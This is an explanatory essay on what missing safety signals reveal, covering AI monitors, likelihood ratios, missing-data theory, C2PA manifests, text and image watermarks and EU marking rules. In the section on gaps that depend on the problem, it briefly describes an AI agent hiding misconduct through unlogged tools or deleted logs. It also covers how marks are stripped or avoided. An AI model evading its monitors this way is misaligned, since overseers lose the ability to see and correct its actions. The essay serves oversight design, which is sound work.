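# Missing safety signals in AI oversight: what silence shows and how to make it informative

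## What oversight signals are and when a missing one tells you something

An oversight signal is any mark, alert, record or statement that people rely on to learn what an AI system is, what it did or what its developers trained it on. Examples include a watermark in a generated image, an entry in an incident log, a model's admission that it took a shortcut, and an alert from a monitor (a program, often itself an AI model, that reads another system's actions or reasoning and flags problems). Many of these signals appear only when there is something to report, so the people who depend on them usually see silence, meaning the absence of a signal where one could have appeared.

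Silence from a safety check may mean that nothing is wrong, that the check never ran, that it ran on other cases, or that it ran and missed a fault. These can look identical to the overseer. Engineers, medical statisticians and geologists faced this ambiguity long before AI oversight existed, and most of their reasoning applies to it.

### The valve lamp at Three Mile Island

At 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed to let out steam and water. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open. The valve's lamp on the control panel went dark, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

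The lamp showed whether power was reaching the control that opened the valve, not whether the valve was open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need for Change* (1979), found that the lamp showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Cooling water drained through the open valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the system lost some 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity.

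Other evidence was available the whole time. The pipe leading away from the valve reached 285°F, and one of the plant's emergency procedures listed 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But that pipe usually ran hot because of a slight leak, and the shift supervisor attributed the reading to leftover heat. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island linked the operators' trust in the lamp to their failure to heed the other indications. The operators also cut back the emergency water supply because they believed the system was too full. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the water running, even with the valve stuck open.

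### Failing open and failing closed

A check fails open if the system carries on as though the check had passed when it actually broke or did not run. It fails closed if the system instead stops or treats the case as not cleared. The valve lamp failed open. The panel was dark when the valve stuck, as it would have been if the bulb had burnt out, and the operators took the dark panel to mean that nothing was wrong.

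Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic statement of the alternative in computer security in 1975, in a list of eight design principles for protecting information. One principle, "fail-safe defaults", which they credited to E. Glaser in 1965, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, so that a system refuses everyone who hasn't been given permission. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to lock out someone who should get in, and that person soon complains. If the mechanism instead lists the people to keep out, a bug tends to let one of them in, which may go unnoticed during normal use.

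Many AI monitors treat each session as acceptable unless they flag it, so a crashed monitor produces the same output as a working monitor that finds nothing to flag. If the process instead required an "examined and clear" record for every session, a crash would leave a growing number of sessions without one.

Refusing by default has its own dangers, however. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle*, points out that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind systems that give people information. If such a system wrongly refuses a request, the user keeps what they had before. When software controls physical things, a refusal can cause harm. In the Finnish town of Lappeenranta, an attack on a heating system's internet connection cut the heaters off from their central server. They rebooted repeatedly without restoring the link and eventually shut the heating down in freezing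 weather. Massacci also describes the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019, whose pilots tried and failed to override the anti-stall software while it was receiving faulty sensor data. He notes that a US Department of Homeland Security catalogue requires organisations to select a failure mode but gives no method for selecting one.

The dilemma is usually milder for oversight signals, because a system that has not been cleared need not be switched off. A company can keep a service running and mark the sessions from a monitoring outage as unexamined, but somebody then has to review them.

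### The likelihood ratio

To find out what a silence is worth, compare two probabilities: how likely the silence would be if there were a problem, and how likely it would be if there were none. Dividing the one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

LR(silence) = P(silence | problem) ÷ P(silence | no problem)

The vertical bar means "given". A ratio of 1 means silence carries no information. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more strongly silence counts against a problem. The ratio can also be above 1, in which case silence is evidence of a problem.

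The ratio then multiplies the odds that someone gave the problem beforehand:

odds after silence = odds before × LR(silence)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 10% probability corresponds to odds of 1 to 9.

The valve lamp, for example, would be dark once the power to the valve's control had gone off, whether the valve had shut or stuck. The probability of a dark lamp was close to 1 in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities was also close to 1. Seeing the dark lamp therefore gave the operators no reason to change what they already believed about the valve.

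The numerator of the fraction is the miss rate (or false-negative rate), the share of real problems for which no signal appears. The denominator is the share of harmless cases that raise no false alarm, which is close to 1 for any check people will tolerate. When false alarms are rare, the likelihood ratio of a silence is therefore about equal to the miss rate, so an engineer needs to know the miss rate to judge how much a silence shows.

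### Testing the slogan

"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is the usual warning against reading too much into silence. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the phrase to an argument among British geologists in the 1890s. Henry Howorth had proposed that Danish pirates brought certain foreign boulders to England as anchor stones. He argued that a glacier carrying them would have left a ridge of debris at its front edge, and asked where the ridge was. Thomas Sheppard replied in 1895 that someone had already identified a possible ridge, and that a missing one would prove little anyway. He quoted the slogan, crediting it to his colleague Dugald Bell.

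Two years later Bell himself argued from missing evidence. Some geologists held that the sea had once covered the land and that drifting ice had dropped the boulders. Bell answered that a sea at that level would have left traces in countless places across the country, but geologists had found hardly any. He considered and rejected the possibility that later glaciers had scraped the traces away. This argument need not contradict the remark that Sheppard attributed to him, because the marks of a sea across a whole country are far less likely to all be missing than a single ridge is.

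A century later, the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) used the slogan to criticize a habit in their own field, in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. Researchers were calling a clinical trial "negative" when it found no statistically significant difference between treatments, and readers took this to mean that no difference existed. One trial compared a drug, octreotide, with an injection treatment, sclerotherapy, for bleeding from swollen veins. It enrolled 100 patients, although the investigators reported calculating that they needed 1,800. With 100, the trial had only a 5% chance of reaching significance if the difference they considered worth finding was real. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their data were compatible with a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

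The likelihood ratio makes plain how bad this was. Under the usual convention, a trial of two identical treatments also has a 5% chance of reaching significance, by luck. "Not significant" therefore had a probability of 95% if the difference was real and 95% if there was none. The ratio is 1, the same as for the lamp. A trial large enough to have a 90% chance of finding the difference would give 10% divided by 95%, or about 0.11, and its silence would bring an even bet down to roughly one in ten. (These figures use only the verdict "not significant"; a trial's full data carry more.)

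The octreotide trial was not unusual. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 trials from 1978 and 1979 without significant results, of which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. They also cite an overview of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, after heart attacks. The combined results showed that the drugs cut mortality by 22%, but only five of the trials had reached significance separately, and doctors were slow to recognize that the treatment worked. Altman and Bland advise anyone who hears that there is "no evidence" to ask first whether there is any information at all.

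None of this makes the slogan true as it stands. According to Brewer's summary of a 2009 probabilistic analysis by the philosopher Elliott Sober, missing evidence is strong evidence of absence if the evidence was very likely to turn up, but only very weak evidence if it was unlikely to. Suppose a signal has probability *s* if there is a problem and *f* if there is none. The likelihood ratio is then *s/f* for a signal and (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*) for silence. If *s* is larger than *f*, the first ratio is above 1 and the second is below 1. Anyone who treats an alert as evidence of a problem must therefore treat the lack of an alert as some evidence against it.

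The two effects can differ enormously in size. Suppose a check catches 1% of problems and raises a false alarm in one harmless case out of 10,000. An alert multiplies the odds of a problem by 100. Silence multiplies them by about 0.99, which lowers a 10% suspicion to 9.9%. Sober commented on such cases that when something makes a small difference, it often seems harmless to say that it makes none. The slogan is a fair approximation where signals are rare and a serious mistake where they are common, so the number to find out is *s*. The same is true of a whole series of tests. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), finding no harm is real evidence if harm is common enough to expect and nearly worthless if harm is rare.

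Brewer thinks this probabilistic view leaves something out. Geologists disagree by billions of years about when the Earth's plates began to move. Some of them argue from the absence of certain rocks in older layers, even though nobody can strongly expect such evidence to survive that long. He defends the practice because treating the absence as meaningful pushes researchers to check whether those rocks always form when plates move and whether erosion would have destroyed them. That seems like good advice about what to investigate, but it gives no reason to believe the conclusion more firmly in the meantime, and someone deciding whether to release an AI system has to act on the belief.

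### Five links between a problem and a reader

The probability of a signal given a problem is rarely one number that somebody can look up. It is the product of several events, all of which have to happen before a problem reaches a person:

1. The check covers the case.
2. The problem produces a signal.
3. The signal survives until something or someone examines it.
4. The examination detects it.
5. A person reads the result.

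Coverage is the share of relevant cases that the check examines. It can be incomplete because a monitor samples only some sessions, or watches an agent's commands but not its emails. The range a check can measure also matters. Several instruments at Three Mile Island went off scale during the accident because their designers had not built them to measure accident conditions.

A case can be fully covered and still produce no signal. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that leave out safety-critical findings when the user gives them a narrow task, but report the same findings when the user asks an open question. The paper therefore attributes the omission to how the instruction limits what a model reports, rather than to what it can perceive. The model is doing the task as posed, so someone who asks a diagnostic model about one feature of a scan learns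 little about a second feature when the model doesn't mention it.

Whether a record survives depends on how it is stored and how much time passes. At Three Mile Island, the alarm printer ran more than two hours behind events and at one point jammed, and the plant lost that information. A data recorder that the reactor's supplier had installed temporarily for the start-up happened to still be in place, and it preserved much of the data investigators later used. Archaeologists constantly have to consider whether evidence would have survived. According to Efraim Wallach, as Brewer reports, missing evidence means more in archaeology because settlements leave a lot of material behind and stone and metal tools rarely perish.

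Evidence from before and after a gap can help show that a missing signal would have survived. The geologist Robert Stern reasons that if rocks from an earlier and a later period are both well preserved, rocks from the period in between would have been preserved too, so a gap there is probably real. The same reasoning applies to a log with ordinary entries before and after a quiet hour. Brewer objects that something peculiar to the interval may have destroyed the evidence. This objection has some force for logs, because whatever caused a problem during the quiet hour may also have interrupted the logging.

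Detection means recognising what the trace indicates. At Three Mile Island, the hot drain pipe was a signal that had been covered, emitted and had survived, but the people looking at it classified it as normal. An AI monitor fails at the same link when it reads a complete transcript of harmful behaviour and scores it as harmless.

The last link fails more often than designers expect. Two lights on the Three Mile Island control panel showed that valves on the emergency feedwater lines were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. Eight minutes passed before anyone found that no water was getting through. Meanwhile, more than 100 alarms had gone off, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and one operator later told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Some key indicators were on the back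 of the control panel.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company monitors an AI agent. The monitor covers 80% of sessions, and 95% of the covered sessions leave records that survive until review. When a session with a problem has a surviving record, the monitor flags it 70% of the time. That figure combines the chance that the problem left a visible trace with the chance that the monitor recognised it. Staff read 90% of the flags. These numbers are invented, but they would be respectable for a real team.

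Now follow 1,000 sessions that each contain a problem.

| Stage | Problems still on course to be seen | Lost at this stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All problem sessions | 1,000 | |
| Monitor covers the session | 800 | 200 |
| Record survives | 760 | 40 |
| Monitor flags the problem | 532 | 228 |
| Someone reads the flag | 479 | 53 |

About 521 of the 1,000 problems go unreported, a miss rate of 52%, although each stage looked fairly reliable on its own. Multiplying the percentages is valid as long as each describes the cases that got through the earlier stages. If only the monitor improved, and it flagged every problem in every surviving record, 316 of the 1,000 would still go unreported.

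Suppose next that 98% of harmless sessions stay silent and the other 2% produce false alarms, which staff read. The likelihood ratio of silence is then 0.52 divided by 0.98, or about 0.53. If the company already had reason to put the probability that a session was harmful at 10%, silence would lower the odds from 0.111 (1 to 9) to 0.059, a probability of about 5.6%. An alert has a likelihood ratio of 0.479 divided by 0.02, or about 24, and would raise the same 10% to about 73%.

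The 5.6% figure applies when the reviewer doesn't know whether the monitor examined this session. If the company finds that the monitor skipped it, silence was certain whether or not anything went wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the suspicion stays at 10%. If the company finds that the monitor did examine it, the suspicion falls to about 4.4%. The 5.6% is an average over these two situations, and a reviewer could tell them apart with a single log line recording whether the monitor examined the session. Without that line, the reviewer lowers the suspicion even for sessions the monitor skipped.

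Some evaluators build the distinction into their verdicts. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out tasks in a digital workspace, defines the signs of unsafe behaviour for each case before the run begins. If one of them appears, the run counts as unsafe, even if the agent later fails the task. If none appears, the evaluators check whether the surviving records are adequate to support a safe verdict. If they are not, the run counts as inconclusive. The evaluators judge task completion separately, so an agent that fails its task can still receive a safe verdict if the records support it.

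Language models increasingly do such reviewing, and *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests whether they can tell the two kinds of silence apart. Each prompt gives a model evidence with something missing, and the model must answer "certified negative" or "unknown". One version of the prompt leaves out the rule for deciding, to measure how the model treats missing evidence by default. Other versions state the rule, with or without an instruction to reason step by step.

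### When the gap depends on the problem

The worked example applies the 80% coverage of all sessions to the sessions that contain problems. This is justified only if the monitor skips sessions for reasons unrelated to what happens in them.

Statisticians describe this with terms that go back to Rubin (1976), *Inference and Missing Data*. The textbook explanation in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates them with a weighing scale. If the scale's batteries run out and every object is equally likely to go unrecorded, the data are missing completely at random. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces than on hard ones, and the analyst has recorded the surface, the data are missing at random, a confusing name for losses that depend only on things the analyst has recorded. The analyst can then analyse soft and hard surfaces separately. If the scale fails more often on heavy objects,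 the data are missing not at random, because the chance of losing a weight depends on the weight itself. In that case, the recorded weights don't show that heavy ones are missing.

All three kinds of missing data occur in AI oversight. A server that drops one log file in twenty, regardless of its contents, loses data completely at random. A monitor that skips very long sessions loses data at random in the statisticians' sense, provided the company records session length, because the company can then calculate separate likelihood ratios for long and short sessions. But the problem itself causes the gap when an agent misbehaves using a tool that writes to no log, when it deletes the log afterwards, or when a user with bad intentions chooses an access route he knows nobody monitors.

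Rubin showed that an analyst updating a belief by a likelihood ratio, as above, can ignore the process that made data go missing if the data are missing at random and whatever governs the losses is distinct from the quantity under study. An agent that hides its own misconduct violates the first condition.

The damage is easy to calculate. Keep everything in the monitor example as it was, including overall coverage of 80% and a 10% rate of problems, and change only how much of the coverage falls on sessions with problems. (Covered harmless sessions raise false alarms 2.5% of the time throughout, the rate that produces the original 2%.)

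| Coverage of sessions with problems | Problems that go unreported | Suspicion after silence | Suspicion if the monitor skipped the session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 52% | 5.6% | 10% |
| 60% | 64% | 6.8% | 20% |
| 40% | 76% | 7.9% | 30% |
| 20% | 88% | 9.1% | 40% |
| 0% | 100% | 10.2% | 50% |

The company's dashboard would show 80% coverage in every row. In the bottom row, only harmless sessions trigger alerts, so the ratio is above 1 and silence slightly raises the suspicion.

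The right-hand column matters more. If losses are random, a skipped session is no evidence either way, and the suspicion stays at 10%. If the monitor tends to miss sessions with problems, a skipped session is evidence of a problem. At 40% coverage of problem sessions, a skip should triple the suspicion, and a reviewer who leaves it at 10% makes a worse error than the one who misjudged the silence. Anyone can compute from the overall coverage how much random loss weakens a check. That calculation doesn't work when the loss is tied to the problem, because the surviving records don't show how much is missing. This kind of loss also weakens the check mostly in the cases that the company built it to catch.

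*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* offers two responses to data missing in this way. One is a what-if analysis, like the table, which shows how much the conclusion changes under different assumptions. If the company would make the same decision at 5.6% and at 10.2%, it does not need to know which row is correct. The other is to collect more data on why the data are missing. A team could review a few hundred skipped sessions by hand and compare their rate of problems with the rate in the sessions the monitor covered.

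## Reading content that carries no AI mark

A content mark is a watermark or signed metadata that shows where a text, image, video or recording came from. AI companies add these marks to their systems' output so that people can recognise it later. As with a monitor that raises no alert, how much a missing mark shows depends on whether the generator added one, whether it survived copying and uploading, and whether the person checking had a tool that could read it.

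### Signed metadata

The main open standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that grew out of projects by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Its unit is the manifest, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. Companies often call this a Content Credential. A camera or image generator produces one in four steps:

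1. It writes the statements, for example that a particular AI system generated the image.
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short string that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone changed the file, and adds the hash to the manifest. This binds the manifest to that file.
3. It signs the manifest with a private cryptographic key and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's owner.
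4. It stores the manifest in the file.

A viewing program then makes three checks, described in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026). First, it looks for a signed manifest in the file. Second, it checks whether the signature is valid and whether the signer's certificate is on a list of trusted signers. Third, it recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.

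If someone alters the statements or the picture after signing, one of these checks fails and the viewer can display a warning. If the whole manifest is gone, the viewer has nothing to check, and the file looks the same as one that never had a manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore calls a manifest "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent".

Even a valid manifest supports only a narrow conclusion. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the C2PA specifications make only two security claims: that a validator can detect tampering with the credentials, and changes to certain parts of the file. The second claim does not cover a set of excluded positions in the file. A signature shows who vouched for the manifest's statements, not whether they are true, so the viewer still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

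### Watermarks in text

Plain text has nowhere to store a manifest, so any mark in it has to be made from the words themselves. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and when several are plausible, a random number determines which one is used. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the example "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey".

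The watermark replaces the random number with one that Claude's software computes from a secret key and the previous few words. The choices still look random to a reader, and neither "overcast" nor "grey" becomes more common overall. But someone with the key can recompute the numbers for a passage and check how often its words match the choices Claude would have made. The more often they match, the more likely it is that Claude was involved.

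Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the general approach in 2022. Google tested whether the watermark harmed quality by serving a watermarked model to some Gemini users, and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A simplified version of Google's method shows where the detector's evidence comes from. At each step, the model draws two candidate words from its probabilities. The key and the preceding words determine whether each word scores 0 or 1, as if by coin toss. The model writes the candidate with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie. In text written without the key, about half the words score 1.

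Suppose the model is choosing between two equally likely words. Half the time, both draws produce the same word, which has a 50% chance of scoring 1. The other half of the time, the draws differ, and the chance that at least one scores 1 is 75%. Marked text therefore scores 1 in 62.5% of such places. Where only one word fits, both draws produce it, and the chance of scoring 1 is 50% with or without the mark.

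A detector counts the 1s. Suppose that it announces a mark only above a threshold that at most 1% of unmarked passages would reach.

| Marked passage | Expected 1s | Expected 1s without a mark | Chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 words, each a choice between two | 125 | 100 | about 89% |
| 200 words, one in five a choice between two | 105 | 100 | about 5% |
| 20 words, each a choice between two | 12.5 | 10 | about 8% |

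Google's actual method runs many rounds of this contest for each word, which gets more evidence from a passage, but the passage's length and how freely the model can choose its words matter in the same way. If the detector finds nothing in the first passage, the likelihood ratio is about 0.11, which is strong evidence against this mark. For the other two passages the ratio is above 0.9, so finding nothing is almost no evidence that the mark is absent.

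Anthropic describes the same limits for Claude. Detection works poorly on small samples. Factual passages carry less of a mark because they leave fewer word choices. For example, after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right. Code also carries less because it often has to be exact, although comments leave some room. When Claude only corrects the grammar of a human text, only the corrections can carry the mark, and there may be too few of them to detect it.

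Anthropic gives no detection rates, so an outsider can't calculate the miss rate for a passage of, say, 300 words. Young and colleagues left text out of most of their analysis, partly because watermark detection in text can have high error rates and is less accurate on short passages.

### Watermarks in images

An image has much more room for a watermark than text does. An encoder slightly changes the image's data in a pattern that people can't see, and a decoder recovers the pattern, often even after someone has altered the image. According to the United Nations University (UNU), Google uses its SynthID system for photos, audio, video and text.

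A manifest can describe an edit precisely but may be lost when someone takes a screenshot. An image watermark usually holds little information, but it may remain in the screenshot, and it can hold an identification number that leads to a stored copy of the manifest. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) therefore recommends using the two kinds of mark together.

Young and colleagues counted 60 possible combinations of results when a company signs an image in a secure data centre, watermarks it and stores a fingerprint, which is a hash designed to stay the same after small edits. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one originally signed. In all 20, either the file's own manifest passed every check or a watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. Young and colleagues expect most files to produce no provenance result until C2PA becomes more common.

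### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the audio, images, video and text their systems produce in a form that software can read, and to make this output detectable as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). Companies that breach the duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

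Providers do not have to retroactively mark images, audio or video that their systems generated before 2 August 2026. From then until December, the marking duty covered only systems new to the market. The lack of a mark on an image from 2025 is therefore weak evidence of whether AI generated it.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, sets out the details. Signing is voluntary, and by Anthropic's count around 190 organisations have signed. For images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, signatories generally have to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark, and very short text needs none. The code requires watermarks in plain text longer than 200 tokens but acknowledges that they may be less reliable there than in very long text.

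Signatories must also offer a detector, usually free, but they may restrict the detector for plain text to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers. The code asks for low error rates but doesn't set a figure. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their marks against internal ones. Someone who gets a "no mark found" result from a compliant detector therefore doesn't know its miss rate.

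The code requires the detector to provide, on request, a signed result that includes a hash of the submitted content, an identifier for the detector and the time. A person who finds no mark can then at least prove that the detector checked that file.

A good deal of AI output needs no mark at all. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) interpret the law, and among the things they leave out are:

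- source code, including the comments that form part of it
- single words, image captions and other very short outputs
- messages that pass only between machines
- technical output that stays within a company, under certain conditions
- grammar correction, translation, transcription and standard photo editing

Summaries and rewrites that change the style, structure and meaning of a text need a mark. So does a photograph if inserting or removing a person changes its meaning.

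Because of the exemptions, what a missing mark shows depends on the provider as well as the type of content. Anthropic watermarks Claude's translations, though the guidelines don't require it, because Claude chooses every word of them. If a long translation has no Claude mark, that is some evidence that a recent Claude model didn't produce it. The same inference doesn't work for a provider that uses the exemption and leaves its translations unmarked.

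### How marks go missing

The simplest reason for a missing mark is that the generator never added one. Someone who wants unmarked pictures can look for a generator whose maker ignores the law or doesn't know about it. Even a provider that marks its output may have gaps. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the Claude models that carry text watermarks, which now include many released before August 2026. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, because the method depends on random choices. Claude's file credentials also appear only on platforms that offer its file-generation features.

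Other marks disappear after the file leaves the generator. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file strip C2PA manifests. These are ordinary steps, and the user may not know that they removed the mark. European law requires companies that provide AI systems to mark the output, but the European Commission (2026) only encourages online platforms to preserve the marks. California goes further, according to Young and colleagues' summary of its AI Transparency Act. From January 2027, large platforms there will have to detect standard provenance data, show it to users, and retain it where technically feasible.

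Two audits by Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, measured how much of this information reaches people on social media. In the first, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. In early 2026, the second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five platforms had promised to label AI-generated content.

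| Platform | Share of AI items labelled | Chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67% | 25% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 33% |
| TikTok | about a third | 40% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 46% |

The right-hand column is calculated from the audit's results and assumes that platforms never label a real photograph as AI. It makes the platforms look better than they probably are, because the audit used tools from three companies that mark their images. The labelling rate for all AI images, including those from generators that add no mark, is probably lower.

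The audits counted the labels that users could see, so they can't show how many credentials survived in the files. A platform might read a manifest, display a label and then strip the manifest, or keep it and display nothing. Some labels were missing because platforms didn't read the relevant metadata field. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the press industry's standards body IPTC, explains that Meta's image generator records AI origin in a field that IPTC defined. Instagram recognised some of these images as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

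Indicator also found that whether an item got a label depended on how someone had created it, which device they had used to upload it and where they had posted it. A user who knew these patterns could avoid labels without altering the file, so the averages in the table could be badly wrong for images made to deceive.

Finally, the content may carry a mark that the checker can't read. Only someone with the right key can detect a text watermark. Anthropic's detector can estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write a passage, but it can't recognise another company's watermark or confirm that a human wrote the text. The detector is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and some businesses, but anyone can use a free tool to check files for Claude's credentials.

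Checking for one company's mark tests only whether that company's AI wrote a text, but most people want to know whether any AI did. Suppose a teacher thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI wrote an essay, including a 10% chance that Claude did. The teacher runs a detector that catches 90% of Claude's essays and raises no false alarms, and it finds no mark. The chance that Claude wrote the essay falls from 10% to about 1%, but the chance that some AI wrote it falls only from 50% to about 45%, because the result doesn't change how likely the other AI systems are relative to a human author.

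To close this gap, the code of practice requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Signatories can route a query to every relevant detector, put a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use, or build a shared detector. This would extend coverage to all signatories, but to no one else.

### What finding no mark is worth

In an invented example, someone thinks an image is as likely to be AI-made as real. Generators mark 60% of AI images, half of the marks survive, and the checker detects 95% of those that survive. The check therefore finds a mark in 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.95 = 28.5% of AI images and finds none in the other 71.5%. If it never finds a mark in a real photograph, the probability that an image with no detected mark is AI-made is 0.715 ÷ (0.715 + 1), or about 42%. Even a properly run check that finds no mark lowers the estimate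 only from 50% to 42%.

| AI images marked | Marks that survive | Survivors detected | AI images caught | Chance that an unmarked image is AI-made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 50% | 95% | 28.5% | 42% |
| 60% | 50% | 100% | 30% | 41% |
| 100% | 50% | 95% | 47.5% | 34% |
| 60% | 100% | 95% | 57% | 30% |
| 99% | 98% | 99% | 96% | 4% |

A perfect detector barely helps here, since the detector was already the strongest link. Preserving every mark would help most, but that depends largely on the platforms, and European law only encourages them to do it. In the last row, all three links are nearly perfect, so a missing mark is strong evidence of a real photograph. The open internet is nowhere near this, but a closed system could come close, such as a company's own archive where every image generator adds marks and nothing strips them.

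The first column also hides the fact that whether a mark is missing can depend on what the checker is looking for. The 60% is an average over all AI images, most of which people make for harmless reasons with popular tools. Someone planning a fraud has a reason to choose a generator that adds no marks. If only 10% of fraudulent AI images start out with a mark, the check catches 4.75% of them, and finding no mark lowers the probability that an image is AI-made only from 50% to 49%. A newsroom that receives a damaging picture of a politician should use an estimate for fraudulent images instead of the general average.

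### Readers and unlabelled items

Most people never run a detector, but they see labels as they scroll, and a label on one post may change how they see the next post without one. Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand tested this with fact-checking labels in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In one of their online experiments, participants saw true and false news headlines and said which they would consider sharing. When there were no labels, they would consider sharing about 30% of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried a warning, that share fell to about 16% for those with the warning and rose to about 36% for those without it. Participants apparently took the missing warning to mean that someone had checked the headline and found it accurate.

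A third group also saw labels on true headlines showing that fact-checkers had verified them. In that group, the sharing rate for unlabelled false headlines fell to about 27%. With both kinds of label in use, it was clearer that nobody had checked the unlabelled headlines.

The participants who trusted unlabelled headlines had some reason to, because if fact-checkers label some false headlines and no true ones, an unlabelled headline is a little more likely to be true. Their mistake was in how much they adjusted. The right amount depends on what share of false headlines get labels, which readers are rarely told. By the figures from Indicator's audit, a missing AI label on Instagram should lower a 50% suspicion that a post is AI-generated by only about four percentage points.

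The experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be for AI labels, because an AI label is about how a picture was made, whereas a fact-checker's warning is about whether a claim is false. A reader might see no AI label, correctly conclude that a photograph is real, and then believe a false caption underneath it. A missing label can mislead in this second way even if marking is perfect.

The opposite error is to treat unmarked content as fake. Young and colleagues expect that people who get used to seeing provenance information may grow suspicious of content without it, though they cite no experiment for this forecast. They are concerned about cases such as a bystander filming an atrocity, who may have an old phone or no access to provenance tools. The authorities can then use the missing credentials as a reason to dismiss the film. Their report cites journalism from Iran on how people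 with something to hide have benefited from suspicion of AI.

The report recommends that public tools display only high-confidence results, because weak signals could mislead people. It adds that if distrust of unmarked content grows, tools might also show the result "provenance cannot be asserted". There is already a good case for showing it, because when a tool displays nothing, readers cannot tell whether the file has no manifest or the tool never examined it. The implied-truth experiment also suggests that some readers will take the blank as approval. The wording would need testing, since "cannot be asserted" could easily sound like an accusation.

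### Signing real recordings at capture

If AI marks are easily lost, it may be better to mark real recordings. A camera can sign each photograph as it takes it, so viewers can look for proof that an image is genuine instead of a warning that it isn't. This resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of granting access by permission. Signing also relies on the cooperation of honest photographers, who have good reason to keep a credential intact, rather than that of forgers, who have good reason to avoid an AI mark.

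Leica released the first consumer camera with this feature, the M11-P, in October 2023. Canon, Nikon and Google have since released cameras or phones that support it. From 2028, manufacturers of new recording devices for sale in California will have to let users include provenance data, according to Young and colleagues.

Capture signing can be useful long before most people adopt it. Suppose 5% of real images reach the viewer with a valid camera signature, and forgers attach one to 0.1% of fakes. A signature is then 50 times as likely on a real image as on a fake, so a viewer who initially thought an image equally likely to be real or fake should, on seeing one, put the probability that it is real at 98%. By contrast, a viewer can infer little from the absence of an AI mark until nearly every AI image carries one.

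If only 5% of real images carry a camera signature, a missing signature raises the chance that an image is fake from 50% to just 51%. If 95% of real images carried one, its absence would raise the chance to 95%. It would then be reasonable to infer that an unsigned image is fake, but people with real unsigned footage would be wrongly doubted. Until adoption is that high, a missing signature is most informative when the image comes from a known sender who always signs, such as a news agency with a published policy.

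A signature is strong evidence only if forgers rarely obtain one, and cameras are harder to protect than data centres. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't support high-confidence results. An attacker can own the camera and take it apart to get the signing key, so they call for secure enclaves, which are protected areas of hardware that isolate the key from the rest of the device. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard allows certificates to indicate how secure the signing device is, but viewing tools still have to show this in a way people understand.

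Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in August 2025 and suspended it after someone found a vulnerability in the signing process. According to *C2PA Adoption in 2026*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, all the certificates were revoked and the service was still down in early 2026. Even photographers who had used the feature correctly were left without valid credentials.

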